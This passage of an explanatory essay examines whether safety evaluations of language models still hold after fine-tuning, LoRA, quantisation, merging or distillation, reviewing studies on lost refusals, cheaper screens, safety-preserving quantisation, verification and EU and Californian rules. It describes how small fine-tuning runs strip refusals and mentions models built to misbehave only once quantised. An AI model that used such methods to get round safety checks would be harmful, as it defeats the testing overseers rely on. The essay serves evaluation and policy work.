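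Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *When Safety Routing Breaks* by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 100 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions. After only 25 updates (five passes through the data, 20 examples at a time), the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer had risen from 6.2 to 75.4 per cent. For Qwen2.5 7B it rose from 7.3 to 63.6 per cent. Choosing the examples that conflicted least with safety helped Llama somewhat, but the rate was still 52.7 or 66.7 per cent, depending on how they measured conflict, compared with 76.2 per cent for a random choice. The damage therefore occurs even without a few bad examples, though they can make it worse.

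Many people use a cheaper method called LoRA, which leaves the original array of weights *W* alone and trains two thin arrays, *B* and *A*, whose product it adds:

*W* + *BA*

At the setting Guo and colleagues used, LoRA trains about 262,000 numbers for a 4,096 by 4,096 array, instead of 16.8 million. It restricts the pattern of the change but not its size. Llama's rate of harmful answers was 2.4 per cent with 100 examples, slightly better than the original's, but 44.8 per cent with 5,000. Qwen's rate was much lower, at 9.1 per cent. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on only school maths problems also weakened refusals substantially, though less than harmful data did.

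The damage seems easy to reverse. After fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, training on ten safety examples was enough to bring the rate of harmful answers back to zero. Guo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning overrides refusal without erasing it. They also measured a decision margin, the highest score among typical refusal words minus the highest among compliant ones. In the fine-tuned model, the scores of refusal words still rose in the later layers, but those of compliant words overtook them. Copying the state of the last layer from the safe model restored 96.9 per cent of the margin. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model computes its word scores directly from that state, so the copy was almost bound to work. The quick recovery is more persuasive, but they retested the model's other abilities afterwards only with exam-style questions, which would not reveal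 whether it had started refusing harmless requests.

### Fine-tuning a quantised model

Someone with a single graphics card may fine-tune a 4-bit copy, usually by freezing the rounded weights and training LoRA adapters on top. Le fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat this way on 1,000 dialogue-summarisation examples with 100 harmful ones mixed in. After fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 89.4 per cent of the time on the full-precision model and 83.7 per cent on the GPTQ copy.

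In Le's experiment, quantisation did not worsen the loss of safety from fine-tuning. *Toward Safe Quantization-Aware Fine-tuning*, however, concludes that quantised models lose their safety much more easily during fine-tuning. It argues that rounding shifts the starting point of training and then distorts the path training takes. Both could be right, since Le's harmful examples made both models so harmful that there was little room for a difference. *AQUA-LLM* (2025) found that models both fine-tuned and quantised for cybersecurity questions were more robust than models that were only fine-tuned.

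The training method mattered far more than the rounding in Le's experiment. SafeLoRA, a LoRA variant that steers weight changes away from directions that weaken safety, kept the attack rate at 0.2 per cent for both models using the same training data.

### Merging two models

People also combine models that others have fine-tuned from the same original. The simplest way is to average their corresponding weights, which needs no training. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) started with two copies of Gemma-3-1B, having trained one to grade the harmfulness of medical prompts on a four-level scale and the other to refuse jailbreaks.

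| Model | Correct grades (%) | Jailbreaks refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to grade | 77.0 | 0.8 |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8 | 88.0 |
| Average of the two | 12.7 | 81.1 |

The merged model's behaviour is far from midway between its parents', even though every weight is exactly halfway. Three other merging methods gave similar results. Choudhary and colleagues attribute this to the size of the changes, because training to refuse had moved the weights four to five times as far as training to grade, and had used about 29 times as many examples. When they cut the refusal data to match, grading still failed under three of the four methods. Under the fourth, the model recovered only 20 per cent accuracy and lost most of its refusals.

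*Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) found that transplanting more parts of a safety-trained model into its counterpart without safety training sometimes reduced refusals. This is another reason not to expect the parents' results to combine additively.

### Teachers and students

In distillation, developers train one model, the student, to reproduce the output of another, the teacher. The teacher may simply write replies on which the developers fine-tune the student. Alternatively, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every token. If the teacher gives one word 60 per cent and another 30, the student learns both figures and not just the winner. A typical loss combines the two aims:

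*L* = (1 − α) × *L*(reference text) + α × *L*(teacher)

The last term measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and α sets its weight. The student learns to match the teacher only on the training prompts. If none of these is a dangerous request, the loss does not measure whether the student would refuse one.

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* tested distillation on three small models that already refused most harmful requests. Each learned from a larger model in the same family, using 15,000 ordinary instructions. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, Llama 3.2 3B's attack success rate rose from 12.2 to 39.8 per cent when the training used the chat template, and to 29.8 per cent without it. On another set of harmful requests, Gemma 2 2B's rate rose from 16.0 to 51.4 per cent with the template and to 19.2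 per cent without it. The paper attributes the larger increases to the small model's use of the template, but its figures suggest that both models have to use it, because Gemma's rate was 18.3 per cent when only the small model did.

The best-known distilled models are probably DeepSeek's. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B as Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on about 800,000 samples from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 had safety training, but there is no record of any for the distilled model. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that a distilled R1 model did worse than the model it was built on in every safety test. Anyone who relied on the evaluation of either parent model would have been misled. The loss need not be permanent, since *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) reports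 that targeted safety training made the distilled models safer than the ones they came from.

Selecting the teacher's output carefully may not be enough to keep the student safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), students trained on a teacher's safe refusals became less safe. A student can also pick up a teacher's traits from data unrelated to those traits, an effect that *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) sets out to measure.

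### Patches, rewrites and "the same model"

Software engineers routinely rerun a program's tests after patching it. After rewriting it, they may reuse the old tests but not the old results. They don't rely on semantic preservation in these cases, because a patch is meant to change what the program does. Fine-tuning is most like a patch, and distillation is most like a rewrite by someone who has seen only the old program's output. But programmers can sometimes retest only the functions a patch could affect, and evaluators can't narrow their tests in this way after fine-tuning.

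Calling a modified version "the same model" is useful as long as the old results are a reasonable first guess for the new version. They are for a converted file with the right template, and usually for an 8-bit copy, but this is doubtful for a heavily pruned model. They no longer are after further training, even when the training is short and the weights hardly change, since a result of 6 per cent before training became 75 per cent after 25 updates. A fine-tuned Llama is still a Llama for some purposes, because users can tell from the name how much memory it needs and which software will run it, but they can't tell what it will refuse.

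The table does not rank the modifications by danger, though. In the tests by von Rad and colleagues, the GPTQ copy of Llama kept 84.4 per cent of the original's safety score, about the same as the two distilled versions, which had only half as many weights.

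## Whether a cheaper check can replace retesting

Neither the number of bits nor the type of modification reliably predicts how safe a version will be, so someone has to test the version itself. Developers often run quality tests on a quantised model anyway, for instance by comparing its summaries with good ones. It is tempting to let the results stand in for a second safety evaluation, by reasoning like this:

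1. The original passed its safety evaluation.
2. The quantised version scores as well as the original on quality.
3. Therefore, the quantised version is as safe as the original.

The conclusion follows only if any damage to a model's refusals would also show up in its quality scores. That is a reasonable guess, because rounding changes nearly all of the weights, and the same weights produce the summaries and the refusals.

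### Stable quality, fewer refusals

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* tests this guess on 51 combinations of model and format. Kadadekar tested six models with about 1 to 7 billion weights, in llama.cpp formats from 16 bits down to 2 and in 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ versions. Each version answered about 735 quality prompts and 468 safety prompts.

Kadadekar calls a version a hidden danger if its quality stayed within 2 percentage points of the original's, or improved, while its refusals fell by at least 10 points. Nine versions met this definition, and their refusals fell by 12 to 68 points. A tenth version missed it because its quality fell by slightly more than 2 points. The table shows all ten, with quality measured by BERTScore, which compares the meaning of a reply with that of a reference text.

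| Model | Format | Change in quality | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Q2_K (near miss) | −2.1 | −11.4 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
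| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

Some of these figures probably overstate the effect of rounding. Kadadekar ran the llama.cpp files in Ollama and the AWQ and GPTQ files with other software, and seems to have taken the originals from the llama.cpp series. A different template or default setting could therefore explain part of the largest losses, as well as the apparent 8-point rise in quality, which rounding alone is unlikely to cause. When Kaya made an AWQ copy of Llama 3.2 3B and ran it with the same tool as the original, its compliance with jailbreak prompts hardly changed, though the prompts differed from Kadadekar's.

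The shortcut of testing safety only when quality drops fails even if the AWQ and GPTQ files are excluded. Refusal rates fell by more than 12 points in both the Q3_K_S version of Llama 3.2 1B and the Q2_K version of Qwen2.5 7B, while their quality scores rose slightly. A developer using this shortcut would have released both versions without testing their safety.

Kadadekar also calculated, for each of the six models separately, whether higher-quality versions tended to be safer. For all 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, the answer was yes for some models and no for others. This is good evidence against a strong, consistent link between quality and safety. But if the two were unrelated and each model's result were a coin toss, all six models would agree only one time in 32, and about 35 of the 36 pairings would be mixed anyway. So the result doesn't show that higher quality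 goes with lower safety in any particular model, and Kadadekar doesn't claim that it does.

The evidence has other limits. None of the models is larger than the 7-billion class, the prompts are in English, and the judges were language models. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with the first on 89.9 per cent of 11,470 items and its judgements left each of the ten versions in the table in the same category as before, but two automated judges may make the same errors. Quality and safety could be more closely linked in larger models, but someone would have to show this before relying on it, and von Rad and colleagues also found practically no link between the two.

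### Probability, internal states and wording

The usual quick check, perplexity, has the same weakness. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model's safety can fall markedly while its perplexity stays low. It attributes this to the usual aim of quantisation, which ignores which behaviour a change affects. Kaya's model with half the rounding error also passed this kind of check but still behaved differently.

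The check is still useful for rejecting bad files, though a good score is a poor reason to skip the safety test. Kaya's GPTQ quantisation of Qwen2.5-3B went wrong and made the average token of the original model's replies about 11,000 times less likely. Anyone who measured perplexity would have rejected the file.

*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) gives some reasons for caution about replacing retesting with a smaller or simpler safety test. Quantising Llama 3.1 8B with GPTQ cut its score on a multiple-choice safety test from 76.5 to 34.7 per cent, but raised its rate of harmful answers to 300 dangerous instructions only from 9.7 to 11.0 per cent. Testing in English alone would also have missed most of the damage, because the share of safe replies to harmful requests fell by 4.6 points in English and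 by 16.5 in Arabic.

Other researchers look inside the model, where a tool could compare the direction linked to refusal before and after quantisation without generating any replies. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In Kadadekar's tests, the similarity stayed above 0.97 in every AWQ and GPTQ version, including those that had lost most of their refusals.

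One possible reason is that similarity compares only where the direction points. It doesn't measure how far a harmful request moves the model's state along that direction, or whether the later layers still respond. Kaya did measure the movement, but it was not a much better predictor. Doubling Llama's rounding error produced the largest drop in compliance of any altered version, even though it moved the state towards compliance.

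Kadadekar tried three more internal measures. Two concerned the model's confidence and did not distinguish the dangerous versions from the others. The third compared rounding errors in different neurons, the network's individual units. Neurons that responded differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much error as the rest, but this ratio was about the same in safe and dangerous versions.

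Changes in the wording of refusals were more informative. A model trained to refuse tends to use the same few openings, and Kadadekar noticed that these became more varied in versions that refused less. In the GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B, the share of refusals with the most common opening fell by 33.5 points, and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens. Kadadekar's screen combines four such changes:

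- the share of refusals that begin with the most common opening
- the number of different openings relative to the number of refusals
- how evenly the refusals are spread over those openings
- the average length of a refusal

The screen scales each change to lie between 0 and 1 and takes a weighted average. A version that scores 0.10 or more needs a full safety test. The screen flagged 22 of the 45 quantised versions for testing, including all ten in the table.

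The result looks better than it is because Kadadekar used the same 45 versions to set the weights, choose the cutoff and test the screen. The screen still caught all ten when Kadadekar recalculated the weights with each version left out in turn, but the four features and the cutoff stayed the same. With so few cases, catching all ten is also compatible with a true detection rate of only 72 per cent. Simpler screens based on a single change caught between six and nine of the ten. Kadadekar recommends recalibrating the screen before using it on other models and presents it only as a way to decide which versions need testing most urgently.

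Comparing the wording of refusals wouldn't save much work either, because evaluators would still have to send harmful prompts to both versions and collect the replies, which is most of what a direct test requires. Kadadekar's safety runs took about 35 hours of GPU time and the first round of judging about 15, or roughly an hour per version. Retesting a small model on a standard set of prompts is quick enough that a substitute would save little. A dependable substitute would be far more useful for large models, or for evaluations that need weeks of work by experts, but nobody has tested these substitutes in either case.

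### Quantising with safety in mind

If testing every version is too much work, developers might instead use a quantisation method designed to preserve refusals. *Q-resafe*, one of the best-known, repairs a model after quantisation. It sends each of a set of prompts to the original and to the quantised copy, labels the original's reply as preferred and the copy's as dispreferred, and trains the copy on the pairs. The loss for each pair is

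*L* = −log σ( β × [ log(*p*(*y*₊) / *p*₀(*y*₊)) − log(*p*(*y*₋) / *p*₀(*y*₋)) ] )

Here *y*₊ is the original's reply, *y*₋ is the copy's, *p*₀ is a reply's probability before the repair and *p* is its probability now. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the training responds. The loss falls as the original's reply becomes more likely and the copy's less likely.

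The method updates only the weights that seem to matter most for safety, to save time and avoid disturbing the model's other abilities. It scores each weight *w* by |*w* × ∂*L*/∂*w*|, where *L* is the model's loss when predicting a set of replies. This score is a rough estimate of how much the loss would change if the weight were removed. By default, the method updates the 60 per cent of weights with the highest scores.

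*Q-resafe* reports results for two models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B. The original Llama gave harmful answers to 0.3 per cent of harmful requests. The rate was 16.9 to 42.3 per cent for 4-bit copies made with methods that also train the model on harmless example conversations. The training probably caused much of this increase, because the rates for 8-bit copies were almost as high (15.1 to 41.7 per cent). After the repair, a 4-bit copy's rate was 1.8 per cent.

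Most of the improvement seems to come from the preference training. In a separate comparison, ordinary preference training without the selection of weights brought two copies down to 1.5 and 2.4 per cent, and *Q-resafe* brought them down to 1.6 and 2.4 per cent. Selecting the weights mainly saved time, cutting the work from 9.6 and 3.8 GPU hours to 1.2 for each copy.

The repair worked less well under harder conditions. A repaired 3-bit copy gave harmful answers 5.9 per cent of the time and a repaired 2-bit copy 12.4 per cent, about 40 times the original's rate. When the training conversations included harmful ones, the repaired Llama's rate was still more than 13 percentage points above the original's. The method also treats the original as correct, so if the original answered a dangerous request that the copy refused, the repair would train the copy to answer it.

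Critical weight protection, the method that Al Hakim and colleagues propose, needs no further training. It calculates how sensitive the model's loss is to each weight, using the average of the squared gradient (∂*L*/∂*w*)², once on harmful instructions and once on ordinary ones. A weight's safety score is

safety score = sensitivity on harmful instructions − β × sensitivity on ordinary ones

The subtraction is meant to pick out weights that matter especially for safety, not for everything. The method adds a similar score for fairness, keeps the 60 per cent of weights with the highest totals at 16 bits, and rounds the rest to 4 bits.

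Protecting a model this way takes a lot of storage. The average is 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight, so the file would be larger than an 8-bit copy, and 8-bit copies seldom differ much from the original anyway. Al Hakim and colleagues also tried protecting only 20 per cent of Llama's weights, or 6.4 bits on average. The model still resisted harmful requests well, but its accuracy on the multiple-choice safety test fell by 2.7 points.

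The table gives the percentage of safe replies from Llama 3.1 8B to harmful requests in three languages, with 60 per cent of the weights protected. The remaining replies include both harmful and nonsensical ones.

| Language | Original | AWQ | AWQ with protected weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 83.3 | 80.6 | 90.3 |
| Korean | 15.2 | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| Arabic | 31.9 | 24.7 | 89.1 |

These are large improvements, but they don't show that the method preserves the original's behaviour. The protected model's weights should be closer to the original's than the ordinary AWQ copy's are, yet its behaviour in Korean and Arabic is much further from the original's. Protection alone doesn't easily explain this. Although the change was for the better, the original's results would have been a very poor guide to how the protected model behaves.

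A method's success on one version doesn't show that it will work on the next, partly because researchers disagree about which weights to protect. Al Hakim and colleagues compared their scores for choosing weights with the kind that *Q-resafe* uses, protecting 20, 40 or 60 per cent of Llama's weights. At all three levels, *Q-resafe*'s scores did better on one set of harmful requests and their own did better on another. Which weights are "critical for safety" therefore depends on how someone measures safety. Most of the evidence for their method comes from AWQ. They tried only one model on GPTQ, and its rate of harmful answers fell from 15.0 to 13.7 per cent, a difference of four requests out of 300.

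Wee and colleagues add a term to the quantity that quantisation minimises, meant to preserve safe behaviour. Their method needs only ordinary calibration text, and they report better safety than earlier methods in 4-bit versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral. Like the other two methods, it is supported by experiments but has no guarantee. Each quantised model these methods produce therefore has to be checked, as in translation validation, and the only practical way to check a language model is to test it.

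### Proofs for small networks

A proof could in principle replace the test, as the worst-case limit on rounding did for one refusal in the three-weight model. Researchers have automated this kind of calculation for small networks. *QEBVerif* (2022) describes a program that tries to prove that the outputs of a network and its quantised copy differ by no more than a chosen amount for every input in a given region.

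Interval arithmetic can cover a whole region at once, but its bounds quickly become too wide. Suppose *x* lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and the network computes *x* − 0.9*x*. The true result lies between 0.09 and 0.11, but interval arithmetic gives −0.09 to 0.29 because it treats the two terms as unrelated.

*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) uses zonotopes, which keep track of shared uncertainty. A zonotope represents *x* as 1 + 0.1*e*, where *e* can be anything from −1 to 1. The subtraction then gives 0.1 + 0.01*e*, which is exactly the right range. The method follows the input region through both networks, allows for rounding at each layer of the quantised one, and subtracts the results. On small networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions, the more precise form of the method gave bounds 70 to 85 per cent narrower than *QEBVerif*'s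 for the smallest input regions, but *QEBVerif*'s bounds were narrower for larger regions.

A proof about one version may not hold for another. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) checked safety properties of two small classifiers at different bit widths, and some properties held at one width but failed at another. The paper suggests that these properties were already close to failing. Flips in language models similarly tend to occur where the decision margin is small.

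Exact verification is also hard in theory. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) proves that one form of the problem is at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) shows that at a fixed precision the problem is NP-complete, just as it is for unquantised networks. It argues that the extra difficulty in the 2020 result, which many readers attributed to quantisation, came from the richer language that paper used to state the properties being verified.

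NP-complete means that a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. In these networks, each unit either passes on its input or outputs zero. Once someone specifies which units do which, the rest is simple linear algebra. But a network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, a number with 91 digits. Practical tools avoid trying them all, often by accepting looser bounds.

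For a language model, such bounds soon become too wide to be useful. Even with much faster computers, verifiers would still need the property in mathematical form, usually as linear constraints on the inputs and outputs. For a given prompt, we can write "the first token of a refusal scores higher than the first token of a compliant reply" in that form, but not "the reply doesn't help anyone build a bomb".

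### Good faith

Everything so far assumes that any harm from quantisation is accidental. Kaya cites research showing that someone can build a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once quantised. No evaluation of the full-precision model, however thorough, could rule this out. The reasoning about decision margins wouldn't help either, because it holds only if nobody chose the weights with the rounding errors in mind.

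Anyone who applies the original's results to a quantised copy therefore also has to assume that whoever produced the weights acted in good faith. This is easy to accept when a well-known developer publishes the weights and the user does the rounding, but much harder when the 16-bit file comes from an unknown uploader, even if that file has passed every test. Evaluators who test the quantised copy don't need this assumption about the rounding, though their results still cover only the prompts they tried.

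## What laws and company rules say about modified versions

The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 require developers to assess their most powerful models for serious risks. Neither law has a rule specifically for quantised copies, so whether a developer has to test a 4-bit version depends on what counts as "the model" under each law and which changes are large enough to need a new assessment.

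### Which models the European rules cover

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, one that can do a wide range of tasks. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. Every provider must do some paperwork, with exemptions for open-source models. Only providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them for dangers such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks.

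The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a formula for estimating this number:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

Here *P* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. A model with 8 billion weights would reach the 10²⁵ threshold only after training on about 208 trillion tokens, and the longest training run among the guidelines' examples used 36 trillion. Most of the quantisation studies used models with about 8 billion weights or fewer, which almost certainly fall below the threshold. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, but the duty to evaluate mostly applies to much larger models, and hardly anyone has measured how rounding affects refusals in those.

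According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

Most of the detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission accepts as a way of showing compliance. In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and said xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta and Alibaba, whose Llama and Qwen models feature in much of the research on quantisation, were not listed. If they offer a model with systemic risk in the EU, they have to show compliance another way.

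### Versions and triggers in the Code

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* says that an assessment should cover all the versions of a model that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones and those in wide use. Its examples are versions with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. The list omits quantised versions but is only illustrative, and a 4-bit copy that serves most of a company's customers is clearly in wide use.

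Before release, the developer sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report has to describe the versions on the market, any differences in their risks and safeguards, and how their evaluation scores compare. A developer that tested only the 16-bit weights but served a 4-bit copy would struggle to provide that comparison.

One of the Code's opening principles is that an assessment should consider the software around the model and the computing resources available when it runs, because these can affect how well safeguards work. The natural reading is that this concerns how much computation a model can use on a task, for example by reasoning for longer, though it could include quantisation.

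The Code provides for lighter evaluations, which can be automated, at trigger points throughout a model's life. Developers choose these points and have to justify them. The Code's examples include the passage of time, a stage of development and a change in who has access. A developer could make conversion to 4 bits a trigger point, though the Code doesn't specifically require it.

A developer must do a full assessment before releasing a model, and another if there are reasonable grounds to think the case for accepting the risk has been materially undermined. One example in Measure 7.6 is further training that materially changes the model's capabilities or tendencies. If a deliberate change to the model requires a new assessment, the developer must finish that assessment before putting the changed version on the market.

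The Code gives no figure for "material". A 4-bit copy whose refusal rate on requests for help with weapons fell by 12 points would presumably qualify, while an 8-bit copy with no measurable shift would not. But the developer can't tell which it has without testing the copy. The lighter evaluations could show this if they measure refusals in the relevant areas and not just general ability.

### Is a 4-bit copy "similarly safe or safer"?

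Developers can skip some of the work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. The European Commission's Code applies this test to single versions and to one risk at a time. Suppose the risk is help with biological weapons, and a developer wants to compare its own 4-bit copy with the 16-bit original. The test then has four steps:

1. The original must qualify as a safe reference model. It does if it has completed a full assessment, the AI Office has its Model Report, and there is no other reason to think its risk unacceptable. A model that was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 can qualify without the full assessment. The developer also needs to know the reference model well, which the Code takes for granted if the developer made it.
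2. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the copy to cause the harm. This is easy to satisfy if both versions run only on the developer's own servers. It would be much harder if the 16-bit weights were secret and the developer planned to publish the 4-bit ones, because people could then run the copy without the company's filters.
3. The copy must score no higher than the original on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless increases. Rounding usually lowers scores, so most copies would pass.
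4. There must be no known difference in the copy's tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk by a material amount, and no other reasonable grounds to think that the risk has grown.

Under the benchmark condition, a lower score counts in the copy's favour, which is the reverse of a developer's usual quality check. This makes sense for dangerous knowledge, because a model that has lost its knowledge of biology is less useful to someone building a weapon. It also means that a 2-bit copy whose performance has collapsed would pass this step more easily than a good 4-bit copy.

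Refusals matter at the last step because the Code lists training a model to refuse among its examples of safeguards. If a developer had never compared the two versions' refusals, saying that it knew of no difference would be a weak defence. The Code requires a wide safety margin where information is missing, and Kadadekar and others have published cases in which 4-bit copies lost many refusals while their quality stayed about the same. An 8-bit copy should usually pass. For a 4-bit copy, the developer would need at least to compare refusals of dangerous biology questions.

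Losing a few refusals to quantisation matters less if the original weights are already public. Anyone determined to get harmful answers can fine-tune the refusals away, so the loss may not add much to the risk of a deliberate attack.

A version that passes doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk. If it passes for every risk the developer has identified, it is also exempt from the six-monthly updates that the Code requires for a company's most capable models. It still has to appear in the Model Report.

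### When someone else does the rounding

The European Commission's guidelines cite quantisation, distillation and merging as techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. The Commission therefore treats everything a provider does to its own model after the start of the main training run as part of that model's lifecycle. A provider's 4-bit copy counts as the same model and does not need a new set of documents, but the continuing duty to assess systemic risk covers it.

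Somebody other than the original provider who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rough test in the guidelines is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that trained the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much computation trained the original, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

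Quantisation does not come close to this. The guidelines estimate computation by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. Even for GPTQ's four-hour run on a model with 175 billion weights, with the speed and share that the guidelines assume for one common GPU, this gives

1 × 14,400 × (3 × 10¹⁴) × 0.5 ≈ 2 × 10¹⁸ operations

The lower of the two thresholds is about 3.3 × 10²², or roughly 15,000 times as much.

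Harmful fine-tuning takes even less compute. Guo and colleagues removed most of Llama 3.1 8B's refusals by training it on 100 ordinary examples, with five passes through the set. Even if each example were 500 tokens long, this would take about 10¹⁶ operations, less than a millionth of the lower threshold.

So the amount of computation is a poor guide to whether a model still refuses harmful requests. The European Commission had practical reasons for choosing it, since computation is fairly easy to estimate and a high threshold spares the many small developers who adapt existing models. The guidelines call the threshold only indicative, so the Commission could in principle decide that a modification using little computation had significantly changed a model's systemic risk. But its FAQ describes the one-third rule as if it were the whole test, and most people who modify models will probably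 read it that way.

In *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the law firm Orrick infers that the original provider seems to remain responsible for a copy below the threshold, even if someone else made the modification. The exception is when the modifier puts the model on the market under its own name or trademark. Orrick's reading is based on what the guidelines omit, and a court might disagree.

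If Orrick is right, the developer of a popular open-weight model has some responsibility for copies it has never seen. It can't test them all, but under the Code it should plan for them. Its safeguards have to withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, to a degree that suits how it releases the model. Another suggestion in the Code is to watch software repositories and public forums to see how people use a model after release.

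### Measuring behaviour instead of computation

In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) suggest judging whether a modified model counts as new by how differently it behaves. They wrote the study for the Commission's research centre, but it does not represent the Commission's position. They class quantisation and pruning, like fine-tuning, as changes that affect behaviour. They exclude new file formats, and changes of hardware or batch size that leave the output identical. Even a different batch size can change a reply, so not every change of this kind is excluded.

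Their preferred measure adds up the changes in a model's abilities:

*d* = Σ |original's ability − modified model's ability|

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer to count a modified model as new if *d* is above some threshold, because a general-purpose model is defined by the range of things it can do. However, *d* measures only changes in ability, so a copy that kept every ability and lost all its refusals would have a *d* of zero. They recognise that a model's tendencies can change while its abilities stay the same, and suggest that later work could add tendencies to the measure.

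They also describe a measure that compares answers to individual questions:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what two unrelated models with the same scores would reach by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The measure is for multiple-choice tests, but treating refusal as the right one of two answers shows how it works. In the invented case with 400 harmful prompts, the original refused 90 per cent and the quantised version 87.5 per cent. They agreed on 350 prompts, or 87.5 per cent. By chance they would agree on 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 80 per cent, so

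κ = (0.875 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = 0.375

A κ of 0.375 looks low for two versions whose refusal rates are only 2.5 points apart. Most of their agreement comes from both refusing nearly everything, which κ discounts. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave policymakers to set the threshold that determines whether 0.375 is low enough to make the copy a new model. They do not expect anyone to find a way soon to guarantee in advance how far fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour.

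### "Substantially modified" in California

California's SB 53 (2025) applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning and other "material modifications" by the developer. The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The National Law Review lists this among the duties already in effect.

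SB 53 does not define "substantially modified", but it requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework that explains how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to need a new report. From 2027, a state department will recommend updates to some of the law's definitions every year, but it does not have to review "substantially modified".

The AI Act does define a similar term, "substantial modification", for high-risk AI systems such as those used in hiring. It means a change after release that the provider did not plan for in its first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that this definition doesn't transfer well to general-purpose models, which have no single intended purpose.

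A developer in California could therefore decide that a 4-bit copy of its own model is not substantially modified. California requires large developers to publish and follow an approach to such decisions, but does not prescribe the outcome. When a report is required, it must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results. The law does not require the report to mention the precision, software or settings.

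"Catastrophic risk" covers only incidents in which weapons, crimes a model commits without meaningful supervision, or loss of control could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage. It would not include a quantised copy producing more stereotypes or explaining more often how to pick a lock.

One provision bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, and it may apply indirectly to quantisation. A company that presented its 16-bit results as a description of a 4-bit service might break this rule if the difference mattered, though the rule exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

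People who quantise someone else's model have no duties of this kind, because the law applies only to those who have trained, or started training, a frontier model.

### What companies disclose

The Californian approach leaves the decision largely to the companies. Anthropic has proposed something similar for federal law. Developers would publish a system card, which summarises a model's tests and their results, and update it if the model is "substantially modified". That phrase, which also appears in SB 53, would help with quantised versions only if someone decided whether converting a model to fewer bits counts as a substantial modification.

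Companies' other statements about their models don't always make clear whether safety results still apply to a modified version either. Google reported no safety tests when it announced its 4-bit Gemma 4 models, and Anthropic's promise not to lower quality under heavy demand may not cover refusals.

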